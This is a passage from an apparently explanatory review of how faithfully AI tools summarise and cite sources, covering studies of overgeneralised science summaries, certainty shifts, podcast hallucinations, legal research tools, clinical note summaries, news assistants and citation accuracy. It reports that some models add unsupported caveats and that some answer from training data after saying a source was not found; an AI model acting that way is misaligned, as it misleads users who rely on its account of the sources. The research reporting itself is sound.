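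It is hard to judge whether an interpretation goes too far, and because the study used only one annotator, we can't know how often a second would have disagreed. The study also covers only one topic, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional, and the findings are most useful for showing journalists that they should check who made a claim and whether a document makes the argument or only mentions the subject.

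### Summaries of scientific papers

In a much larger study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined how far models broaden research findings. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

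Coders marked a text's conclusions as generalized if they contained a generic, the present tense, or a recommendation. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". The present tense counted because "reduces", rather than "reduced", suggests that a finding applies to people in general and not just those studied. A third, independent coder, who didn't know where each text came from, agreed well with the others on a sample of 100.

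Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many of their summaries did, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

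Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That description understates the problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalized in 40 of its 100 summaries, twice as many as the originals.

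For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee had summaries written by experts for the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, which were not significantly more general than the articles. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times more likely" than the human ones to contain broad generalizations, a figure that Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated. The figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which is larger than the ratio of the two rates. If 40 percent of human summaries generalized, it would mean that 76 percent of the models' summaries did, or not quite twice as many. The experts were also writing for other doctors. Summaries from a university press office, which has reasons to exaggerate, might have been a less demanding comparison.

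The study's figures count both serious and minor changes as overgeneralizations, which affects how much they should worry a reader. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the period and the comparison, which could mislead a doctor. In another case, DeepSeek changed "bariatric surgery was associated with" a lower incidence of cancer to "is associated with", a change most readers would accept.

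In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to overgeneralize from their training texts, since scientists overgeneralize too. Peters adds that many original articles didn't contain the generalizations that appeared in the summaries. Both also suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound widely applicable.

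### Newer models and the strength of claims

The closest thing to a 2026 replication, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a rewritten claim sounds more or less certain than the original, which is a slightly different measure. Models rewrote 397 scientific findings as a newspaper would report them and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports. A judge model then compared each rewrite with its original. The table gives results for the newest large models tested, as percentages of rewrites.

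| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds, but they don't all exaggerate. GPT-5.4 made scientific findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain. Asking models to write like a newspaper also encourages confident language, though human-written news stories about these findings changed the certainty in only 24 percent of cases. The 129 people who checked the method often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), although the judge model matched their average view better than a typical individual did.

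Belem and colleagues also tested smaller models on whole documents. Across 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims they kept in their output, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This task is closer to what a source-grounded tool does, but Belem and colleagues have not yet fully checked this version of their method against human judgments.

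Specific instructions helped more than the earlier study's general request for accuracy. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty cut the share of altered news rewrites from 64 to 42 percent. In the remaining altered rewrites, certainty rose about as often as it fell. The two studies disagree about temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalized conclusions, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion, mostly toward greater certainty.

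Repeated rewriting can compound the effect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence, it raised the certainty 20 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the time after it had paraphrased its own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. This matters for notebooks that contain a Deep Research report, because an answer drawn from that report is a summary of a summary. Spoken sources may lose hedges at the first step. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges, including when retrieval was used to shorten them.

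The latest GPT models can err in the opposite direction, by weakening claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the text would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 percent of the claims and retracted 8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12 percent and retracted almost none.

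Many of the retractions were improvements. Two doctoral students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. Of the changes both classed as retractions, none involved a claim that both thought the paper supported. But they also checked 60 added qualifications, mostly GPT-6 Astra's, and agreed that 36 were redundant. Any request to check the claims triggered such changes. GPT-6 Astra added many unsupported caveats when asked to make a paragraph scientifically accurate, but when asked only to polish, it added no more than the originals contained.

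In a second task, the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results. Every discussion paragraph that GPT-6 Astra wrote contained at least one qualification with no basis in the sheet. Such additions are also unfaithful to the source, even if they look like caution. Telling a tool to be accurate may therefore have led to overstatement in one generation of models and unsupported caveats in the next.

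### Explaining more than the evidence can

"Why" questions invite extrapolation because records often show what happened but not the reason. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that implies more than the evidence can justify. They studied it using phone, wearable and questionnaire data from American college students. They picked days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's usual level, gave a model three days of data, and asked it what might have caused the drop.

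Three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano) wrote 14,922 explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it named a cause that the evidence didn't support. The overreach score is the share of "yes" answers:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16

where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With an open prompt, the average was between 0.14 and 0.17 in the three datasets, or a little over two kinds of overreach per explanation. The models rarely got the order of events wrong. Typically, they described the drop correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

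More data did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues ran each case with basic measurements, then added phone use and conversation, and then location or academic deadlines. The score barely changed in one dataset (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168), but in another it fell from 0.165 to 0.102, mostly at the last step. A model can cite a calendar deadline as a real fact, but it can also use the deadline to build an explanation about stress that the data can't confirm. A notebook of 50 reports could pose the same risk, since it contains many plausible reasons for a fall in ridership, and the reports may not have tested any of them.

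Zhu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the models to keep to the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty. It lowered the average scores by about 40 percent. GPT-5 nano improved most, from about 0.21 to 0.08, while Qwen improved only slightly. Zhu and colleagues used small models and requested a cause in the open prompt, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a large model would overreach when asked for a plain summary. They are more relevant to users who ask a tool to explain something.

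Zhu and colleagues point out that hedging an extrapolation doesn't solve the problem. If nothing in the data relates to stress, "This could reflect stress" still introduces an unsupported idea, and "could" only makes it sound careful.

### Spoken summaries

Audio Overviews add another pressure to go beyond the sources, because two hosts have to keep a conversation going. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) generated podcast scripts from about 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents. A judge model rated each turn from 1 to 5 for how well the source supported it. GPT-4o had the highest average, 3.89. Scripts based on academic papers scored lowest, and those based on policy documents scored highest.

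The models were old by 2026 and the scripts did not come from NotebookLM, so the scores don't measure Google's product. But Dutta and colleagues do give one example from NotebookLM. They asked it for a podcast about the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The remark is true and listeners may welcome it, but it can't have come from the paper, which predates ChatGPT by five years. Nothing in the audio distinguishes such a remark from the paper's contents.

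The added context can also be wrong. In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2025) gave NotebookLM the papers for a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen. The AI hosts placed the university "here in the US" and described its budget as if it were an American university's, with most income from tuition and a smaller share from government. Public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get most of their money from the state.

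Rettberg also made 20 podcasts from a PDF containing one blank page. In one, the hosts read out what seemed to be part of their instructions, which asked for a specific detail or quotation that listeners would find memorable or surprising. In another, they invented a quotation. A blank page is an extreme case, but a format that requires a surprising detail will also push the model to find one in a dull document.

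NotebookLM's AI podcast hosts can also impose a theme on the sources. *NotebookLM's Podcast Feature Is Not Ready for Prime Time*, on the blog Dorf on Law, describes a 2024 test in which a legal columnist uploaded eight of his own columns. The hosts said all eight were about the practical effects of legal labels. That fairly described one column, on campus speech rules. It fit a column on a ban on rapid-fire gun attachments only superficially, because that column favored judges who cared more about function than wording. This was one writer's test of an early version, but people very often ask for what several documents have in common.

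### When going beyond the text is legitimate

People who upload 50 reports often want to know what the reports add up to, and that may be something no single report contains.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this. Science works by generalizing from evidence, and members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them, beyond what happened to the people in the trial. But they object that authors may have limited a conclusion on purpose because the evidence went no further, and a summary that widens it overrides that decision without the reader knowing. They argue that any widening is a fault if the user asked only for a summary. However, this standard assumes that the authors judged their own evidence well. Authors also overclaim, as the warranted retractions that Liao and colleagues found show, and a faithful summary will repeat their overclaims.

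A conclusion can also be too strong for any single document but reasonable for the whole set. Suppose the 50 bus reports cover five cities that raised fares, and ridership fell in four of them. One city's figures would be poor evidence about fares in general. Four out of five are better evidence, though still not proof that the higher fares caused the drop. A planner who asks what the reports suggest about fares should be told that ridership tends to fall after fares rise, provided that the tool has counted the cities correctly and has not left out the fifth.

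Extrapolation seems legitimate when the user has asked for interpretation, the documents give real reasons for it, and the answer makes clear which parts go beyond the documents. Attribution drift and made-up audiences rarely qualify, because users seldom want them and keeping a speaker's name takes only a few words.

Marking the boundary takes more than adding "may" to each sentence. The answer has to separate what the sources record, what the tool concludes from them, and what remains unknown. For the planner, it could read:

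> Fares rose in five cities, and ridership fell in four of them the same year. No report tests whether fares were the cause, and two also mention timetable changes. I infer that higher fares probably reduced ridership somewhat, but none of the reports states this.

The planner can check the first two sentences against the reports and judge the third on its merits. General caveats don't help in the same way. Liao and colleagues had four doctoral students read GPT-6 Astra's revisions. The students found the heavily qualified versions harder to read than the polished ones and thought their authors sounded less certain.

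If a tool doesn't mark its inferences, users have to look for them. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judge models that people could also use. Its items include whether a summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests", whether it credits claims to the same people and studies as the source does, and whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact. Checking these requires reading the original passage, so users lose some of the time the summary saved.

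## Grounded tools tested in law, medicine and news

Lawyers, doctors and journalists check sources as part of their work, and researchers in all three fields have had them grade AI answers by hand. The legal tools drew on publishers' databases, the medical tools on individual patients' records, and the news tools on web search results.

### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both released chatbots that answer legal questions using documents retrieved from the company's own databases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company provided evidence for these claims, so Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested them in *Hallucination-Free?*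 (2025).

The researchers compiled 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions based on the tools' results. Eighty were general questions of law, some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 rested on a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

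Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked the questions of Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They graded every answer by hand. A grader who had not seen the original grades then rescored 48 answers and agreed on 85 percent.

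Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it says something false or cites a source that does not support it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "No" is incorrect. "Yes", citing the 2015 case *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, is what they call misgrounded, because the statement is true but the case, though real, is about police questioning. "Yes" without a citation is incomplete, as is a refusal.

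This definition is mainly about truth rather than faithfulness. If a tool correctly repeats a case that a higher court has since overruled, its answer is faithful to the document, but Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination because a lawyer who relied on it would get the law wrong.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
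| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate in the table is as low as Lexis+ AI's only because it gave so few complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46 percent of its answers were hallucinations, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI.

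Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to include an error. If errors were equally likely anywhere in the text, cutting Westlaw's answers to the length of Lexis+ AI's would have lowered its error rate from 33 to about 22 percent. Length could therefore explain about two-thirds of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

### How real cases lead to wrong answers

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it named a real case that a different judge had decided. The plaintiff was William Luther, so the search had probably matched the name "Luther".

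Other mistakes came from misreading the right document. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*. It also stated that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. This error resembles attribution drift, except that the tool credited the claim to the wrong speaker instead of leaving it unattributed. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, while citing the case in which the state's supreme court struck it down.

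Magesh and colleagues could often work out what caused a hallucination because the tools display the documents they retrieve. A hallucination could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 percent of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw, which often retrieved the relevant text but reasoned about it incorrectly. Agreeing with a user's mistaken premise was rarely the cause for any of the tools.

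Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement reprinted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". The journalist whose podcast had carried the "nearly zero" remark also objected, in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*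 (2024), that the executive had been talking about AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had not tested.

Both objections were fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that tool. The company granted access after the first version of the study came out, and Magesh and colleagues then added the tool. It hallucinated about twice as often as the tool the company had called unsuitable.

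Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). That figure and the study's 42 percent could both be correct, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. But outsiders can't check the 90 percent without the company's questions and grading rules.

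LexisNexis defended a narrower claim in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, writing that its promise "is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In practice, this means the links lead to real documents, as the link in the answer about Judge Wilgarten did. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

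### Newer legal tests

The 2024 rates are out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the study for this reason. New evaluations appear slowly and measure different tasks, according to the survey *From Process to Evidence* (2026), so no later study directly updates the 2024 figures.

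*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested both companies' tools for comparing state laws on yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state has a program for unemployed people who start businesses. The full benchmark has 1,647 questions. The answer key was a compilation that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months preparing each year.

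Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw found 91 percent of the laws in the compilation, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the laws, but 69 percent of its "yes" answers were right. Westlaw limited each query to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background to each question.

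STARA, a research tool from the same Stanford group, scored 83 percent. In 181 cases it reported a law that the compilation lacked. Afane and colleagues checked all 181 and found that 135 were real laws the federal lawyers had missed. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92 percent and showed that the lawyers had at least 8 percent of the answers wrong, about the same error rate as STARA's.

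The group was testing its own tool against competitors, and it fully rechecked only its own tool's errors. This uneven rechecking probably didn't decide the result. In a sample of 47 of Westlaw's 596 apparent false alarms, 5 turned out to be real laws, and applying that share to all 596 would add less than four points to Westlaw's score. A full correction could lower Lexis+ AI's score, because Lexis+ AI currently gets credit for "no" answers about laws that the department also missed.

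Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI tools with lawyers. Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their everyday work. Three specialist legal products and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025, as did lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the sources for 40 percent and presentation for 10 percent. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers scored 69 percent.

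Vals AI suggests that the lawyers lost marks partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for. The choice of products may also favor AI, because companies had to volunteer and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders are missing. At least one participant is also a customer of Vals AI.

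In practice, a lawyer usually works with the tool. In a randomized trial, 127 law students each did two legal tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools made students much more productive on five of six tasks, and that Vincent AI did so without adding hallucinations to their work. The trial compared the students' AI-assisted work with their unaided work, which is more useful to an employer than a comparison with perfection.

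AI errors also appear in real court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without errors. In 2025, according to Afane and colleagues, most reported cases came from general chatbots. But in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

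The newest figures come from systems that researchers built themselves, not from commercial tools. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight combinations of a search method and a language model on the EU's data protection law and a French-language civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Several of the language models were old.

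Their results also show how a low error rate per claim can produce a high one per answer. With keyword search, GPT-5's answers about data protection averaged 18 claims, and on average only 1.5 percent of the claims in an answer were unsupported, but 20 percent of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. That is fairly close to the roughly 24 percent expected if errors were independent.

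### Summaries of patient records

A model that summarizes a patient's notes has the right documents from the start, much like a tool with uploaded files. Asgari and colleagues found low error rates per sentence in this setting, but such rates count a wrong job title and a wrong drug allergy equally. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only one of those studies analyzed the risks to patients, and only two tested the system on data from another institution.

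A comparison with doctors is available for handoff notes, which emergency staff write when they pass a patient to another team. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports 150 ratings each for notes by a language model and notes by physicians, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Language model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
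| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Curation | 4.24 | 4.76 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |

The physicians' notes scored higher than the model's on every measure. They got full marks for correctness in 91 percent of ratings, compared with 65 percent for the model's. The gap was smallest for completeness and largest for readability and curation. The model seems to have included nearly as much of the necessary information but to have chosen and arranged it less well.

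Models did better in an earlier study by Van Veen and colleagues, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* also cites. Their summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as those by medical experts 45 percent of the time and better 36 percent of the time, so the experts' summaries were better in about one case in five. The two results are compatible because condensing a radiology report mostly requires accuracy, while writing a handoff note requires judging what the next doctor needs to know.

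Many medical studies don't measure hallucination. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviews 11 studies, two of which measured it. One of those two found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers. That is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

Google's NotebookLM is particularly hard to evaluate in detail. *MedDiscover*, which describes a system for extracting facts from papers on metabolomics (the study of small molecules in the body), also tested NotebookLM with 30 questions about ten papers. NotebookLM did not show which passages its search retrieved, so the researchers could not fully apply their usual measures of faithfulness and search quality. An outside tester can see that an answer is wrong but may not be able to tell whether the search or the model caused the error.

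### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the largest of these tests. It covers general assistants that search the web, so its results don't apply directly to tools that answer from uploaded files. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages.

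According to an EBU press release (2025), 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, were the most common and affected 31 percent of answers. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 45 percent figure covers every kind of significant problem, so it isn't the share of answers that were false.

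Gemini raised the average a great deal, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the total, the other three averaged about 35 percent. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72 percent of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the others. Google's model did well on the company's own benchmark for answering from a supplied document, so a model that keeps to a supplied document may still do badly at identifying the web sources of its information.

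Some of the assistants' mistakes, such as presenting satire as fact, have no close equivalent in a closed notebook. The BBC/EBU toolkit accompanying the study also lists wrong claims about whether a source was available and wrong credit for syndicated stories, which appear on many sites besides the original publisher's.

ASIS International reports that the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37 percent in the new study. The 37 percent figure presumably covers only the BBC's part of the new study, since the rate for all broadcasters was 45 percent.

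### Curated databases, the open web and uploaded files

Comparing the news and legal studies can't show whether a curated database is more reliable than the web, because their questions and grading rules differ. Vals AI's test is a better comparison because the specialist products and ChatGPT answered the same questions. Both were about 80 percent accurate on the questions they answered. The specialist products, which typically search only legal databases, scored 6 points higher on the quality of their sources. ChatGPT, which searched the open web, cited better sources only for questions that needed the latest information.

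A curated database therefore seems to help mostly with citations, which matters to lawyers because they can't cite a blog post to a judge. But a good collection can't make up for a poor search or misread sources. When Das and colleagues kept GPT-5 and the same data protection law but replaced keyword search with embedding search, the share of answers with an unsupported claim rose from 20 to 36 percent. A narrow collection also leaves more questions unanswered, as with Ask Practical Law AI.

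Searching the open web gives a tool broader and more recent information, but the sources are unvetted and strict grounding is harder to maintain. In Vals AI's tests, ChatGPT sometimes responded that it couldn't find a particular judgment, then answered from its training data anyway. Graders gave some of these answers partial marks.

When users upload files, it is up to them to vet the sources. The software has far less to search, and the user may know the documents well. Hagar and colleagues' test on news documents suggests that these conditions help but don't prevent overstatement. Uploading also doesn't correct false information in a file. The dementia review cites evidence that models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82 percent of cases.

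An uploaded file also lacks the notices a legal publisher attaches to its documents. Westlaw flags cases that are no longer good law, although its AI tool did not always make good use of the flags. If a user uploads only the text of the Missouri camping law, a tool could summarize it perfectly, but the file would not show that the state's supreme court had struck it down.

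## What a citation shows and what it does not

When a tool puts a link after a sentence, a reader can ask whether the cited passage exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether the model used it to write the sentence, and whether it fairly represents its source.

Suppose a report on 12 bus routes in Harwick finds that after a fare increase, ridership fell on 11 routes and rose by 4 percent on route 3, which serves a new hospital. A user asks how passengers responded to the higher fare. The tool answers, "Ridership on route 3 rose by 4 percent after the fare increase", and links to the sentence about route 3. That sentence exists and fully supports the answer. The model almost certainly used it, since such an obscure figure is unlikely to be in its training data. But the answer misrepresents the report by omitting the 11 routes where ridership fell, and a reader who checks only the linked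 sentence won't discover the omission.

In a notebook limited to uploaded documents, a cited source's existence is rarely in doubt, because the software builds each link from the label of a passage it has already stored. On the web, links can break or lead to invented addresses. In both settings, a real link does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. The legal tools, for example, cited real cases for things those cases did not hold.

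### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support in two ways. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support:

precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences that make a factual claim

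Suppose an answer about Harwick has five sentences. Two link to passages that support them. A third states that the council closed route 9, but it links to a passage in which the council only considered closing it. The other two have no links. Precision is 2 out of 3, or 67 percent, and recall is 2 out of 5, or 40 percent. A reader who opened every link would find one mistake, although three of the five sentences lack a supporting citation.

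A tool can easily score well on either recall or precision alone. If it cited all 50 reports after every sentence, recall would be high but precision very low. A tool that correctly cited one sentence and no others would have 100 percent precision but low recall.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both measures and applied them to four early AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Precision averaged 74.5 percent and recall 51.5 percent. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but brought in irrelevant material. The precision and recall figures are now mainly of historical interest.

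Newer tests mostly cover research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of those 11, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the share of cited claims that a judge model found to be supported ranged, among the same 11, from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These reports will therefore look much better supported than they are to a reader who checks only that the links work and the pages are on topic.

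The method used by Onweller and colleagues may understate how often citations support claims. When a link came at the end of a passage, they treated it as a citation for every unlinked sentence before it, including any that the model had left uncited. They also counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from a different benchmark, in which citations were accurate 78 percent of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search.

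More searching seems to make citations less likely to support the claims they accompany. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could call their search tools. When they raised the limit from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. This is a reason for caution about features that browse hundreds of websites for a single report.

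*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors arise in three open-source systems that divide the work of producing a report among several agents. Some agents summarize web pages, others write notes from the summaries, and one assembles the report. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sentences sampled. An agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62 percent.

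In the highest-ranked of the three systems, 85 percent of the errors in the final report came from the agent that assembled it. About 31 percent of that agent's errors were claims that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a link or keeping only some of the links a sentence needed. A claim with a bad citation may therefore have support elsewhere in the sources, but the reader has no easy way to find it. Hirsch and colleagues raised recall by 5 points by telling the assembling agent not to use uncited information and giving it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes.

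Some published figures are hard to interpret. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58 percent of the citations in Perplexity's deep research mode were accurate, which is three or four of the roughly 6 citations in each answer. It also reports that the listed sources supported only 2.5 percent of the relevant statements, of which an average answer had about 7. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the study classed as irrelevant, which were typically introductions and conclusions without factual content.

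### Google's AI Overviews

Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of factual questions with short answers.

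The Times article, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent between the two rounds. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 percent (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40 percent (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi gives 39 percent for the second round. The sources supported 67 percent of the individual claims in the overviews.

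Google called the study seriously flawed. According to Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the company objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble real searches, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another. Errors in SimpleQA's answer key affect the accuracy figures much more than the support figures, because whether a page supports a sentence doesn't depend on the key. The choice of questions could affect both, because SimpleQA includes only questions that an earlier OpenAI model had answered incorrectly, and obscure facts may have poorer sources online.

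The objection about AI grading has some merit. Oumi measured support with its own detector, HallOumi++, and it sells a platform for building such models. Oumi checked the detector by hand and found few mistakes, but the sample it describes had only 25 overviews.

Oumi mentions a limitation that may matter more. Google's links often point to a specific passage on a page, and Oumi checked each overview against those passages, along with the page titles and addresses. Some of the "unsupported" claims may have had support further down the same page, which a reader would find only by reading past the highlighted text.

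### Whether the model used the passage

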